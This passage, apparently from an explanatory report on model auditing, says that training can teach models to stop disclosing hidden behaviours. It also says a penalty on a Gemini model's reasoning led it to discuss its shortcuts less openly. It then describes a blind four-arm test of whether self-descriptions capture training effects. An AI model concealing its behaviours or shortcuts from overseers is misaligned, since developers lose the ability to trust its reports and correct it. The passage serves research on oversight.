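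Training can also make a model disclose less about itself. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often disclosed their hidden behaviours when asked, until further training taught them not to. A developer who rewards a model for reassuring accounts of itself could produce the same effect by accident. Google caused a similar effect when it mistakenly applied a penalty to a Gemini model's written reasoning, which led the model to discuss its shortcuts less openly.

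The four-arm design tests any of these methods more fairly. The developer takes five copies trained on revisions that followed privacy critiques and five trained on revisions that followed child-safety critiques, then describes each copy without using the log. An auditor who doesn't know which copy is which matches each description to one of the two principles. Someone guessing would get at least nine of the ten right only about 1 per cent of the time. Since the arms differ only in their critiques, a score that high would show the critiques had changed what the models learned and the descriptions had captured the change. If the auditor does no better than chance, the developer should compare the copies' behaviour on new conflicts between privacy and child safety. A clear difference in behaviour would mean the descriptions had left it out.
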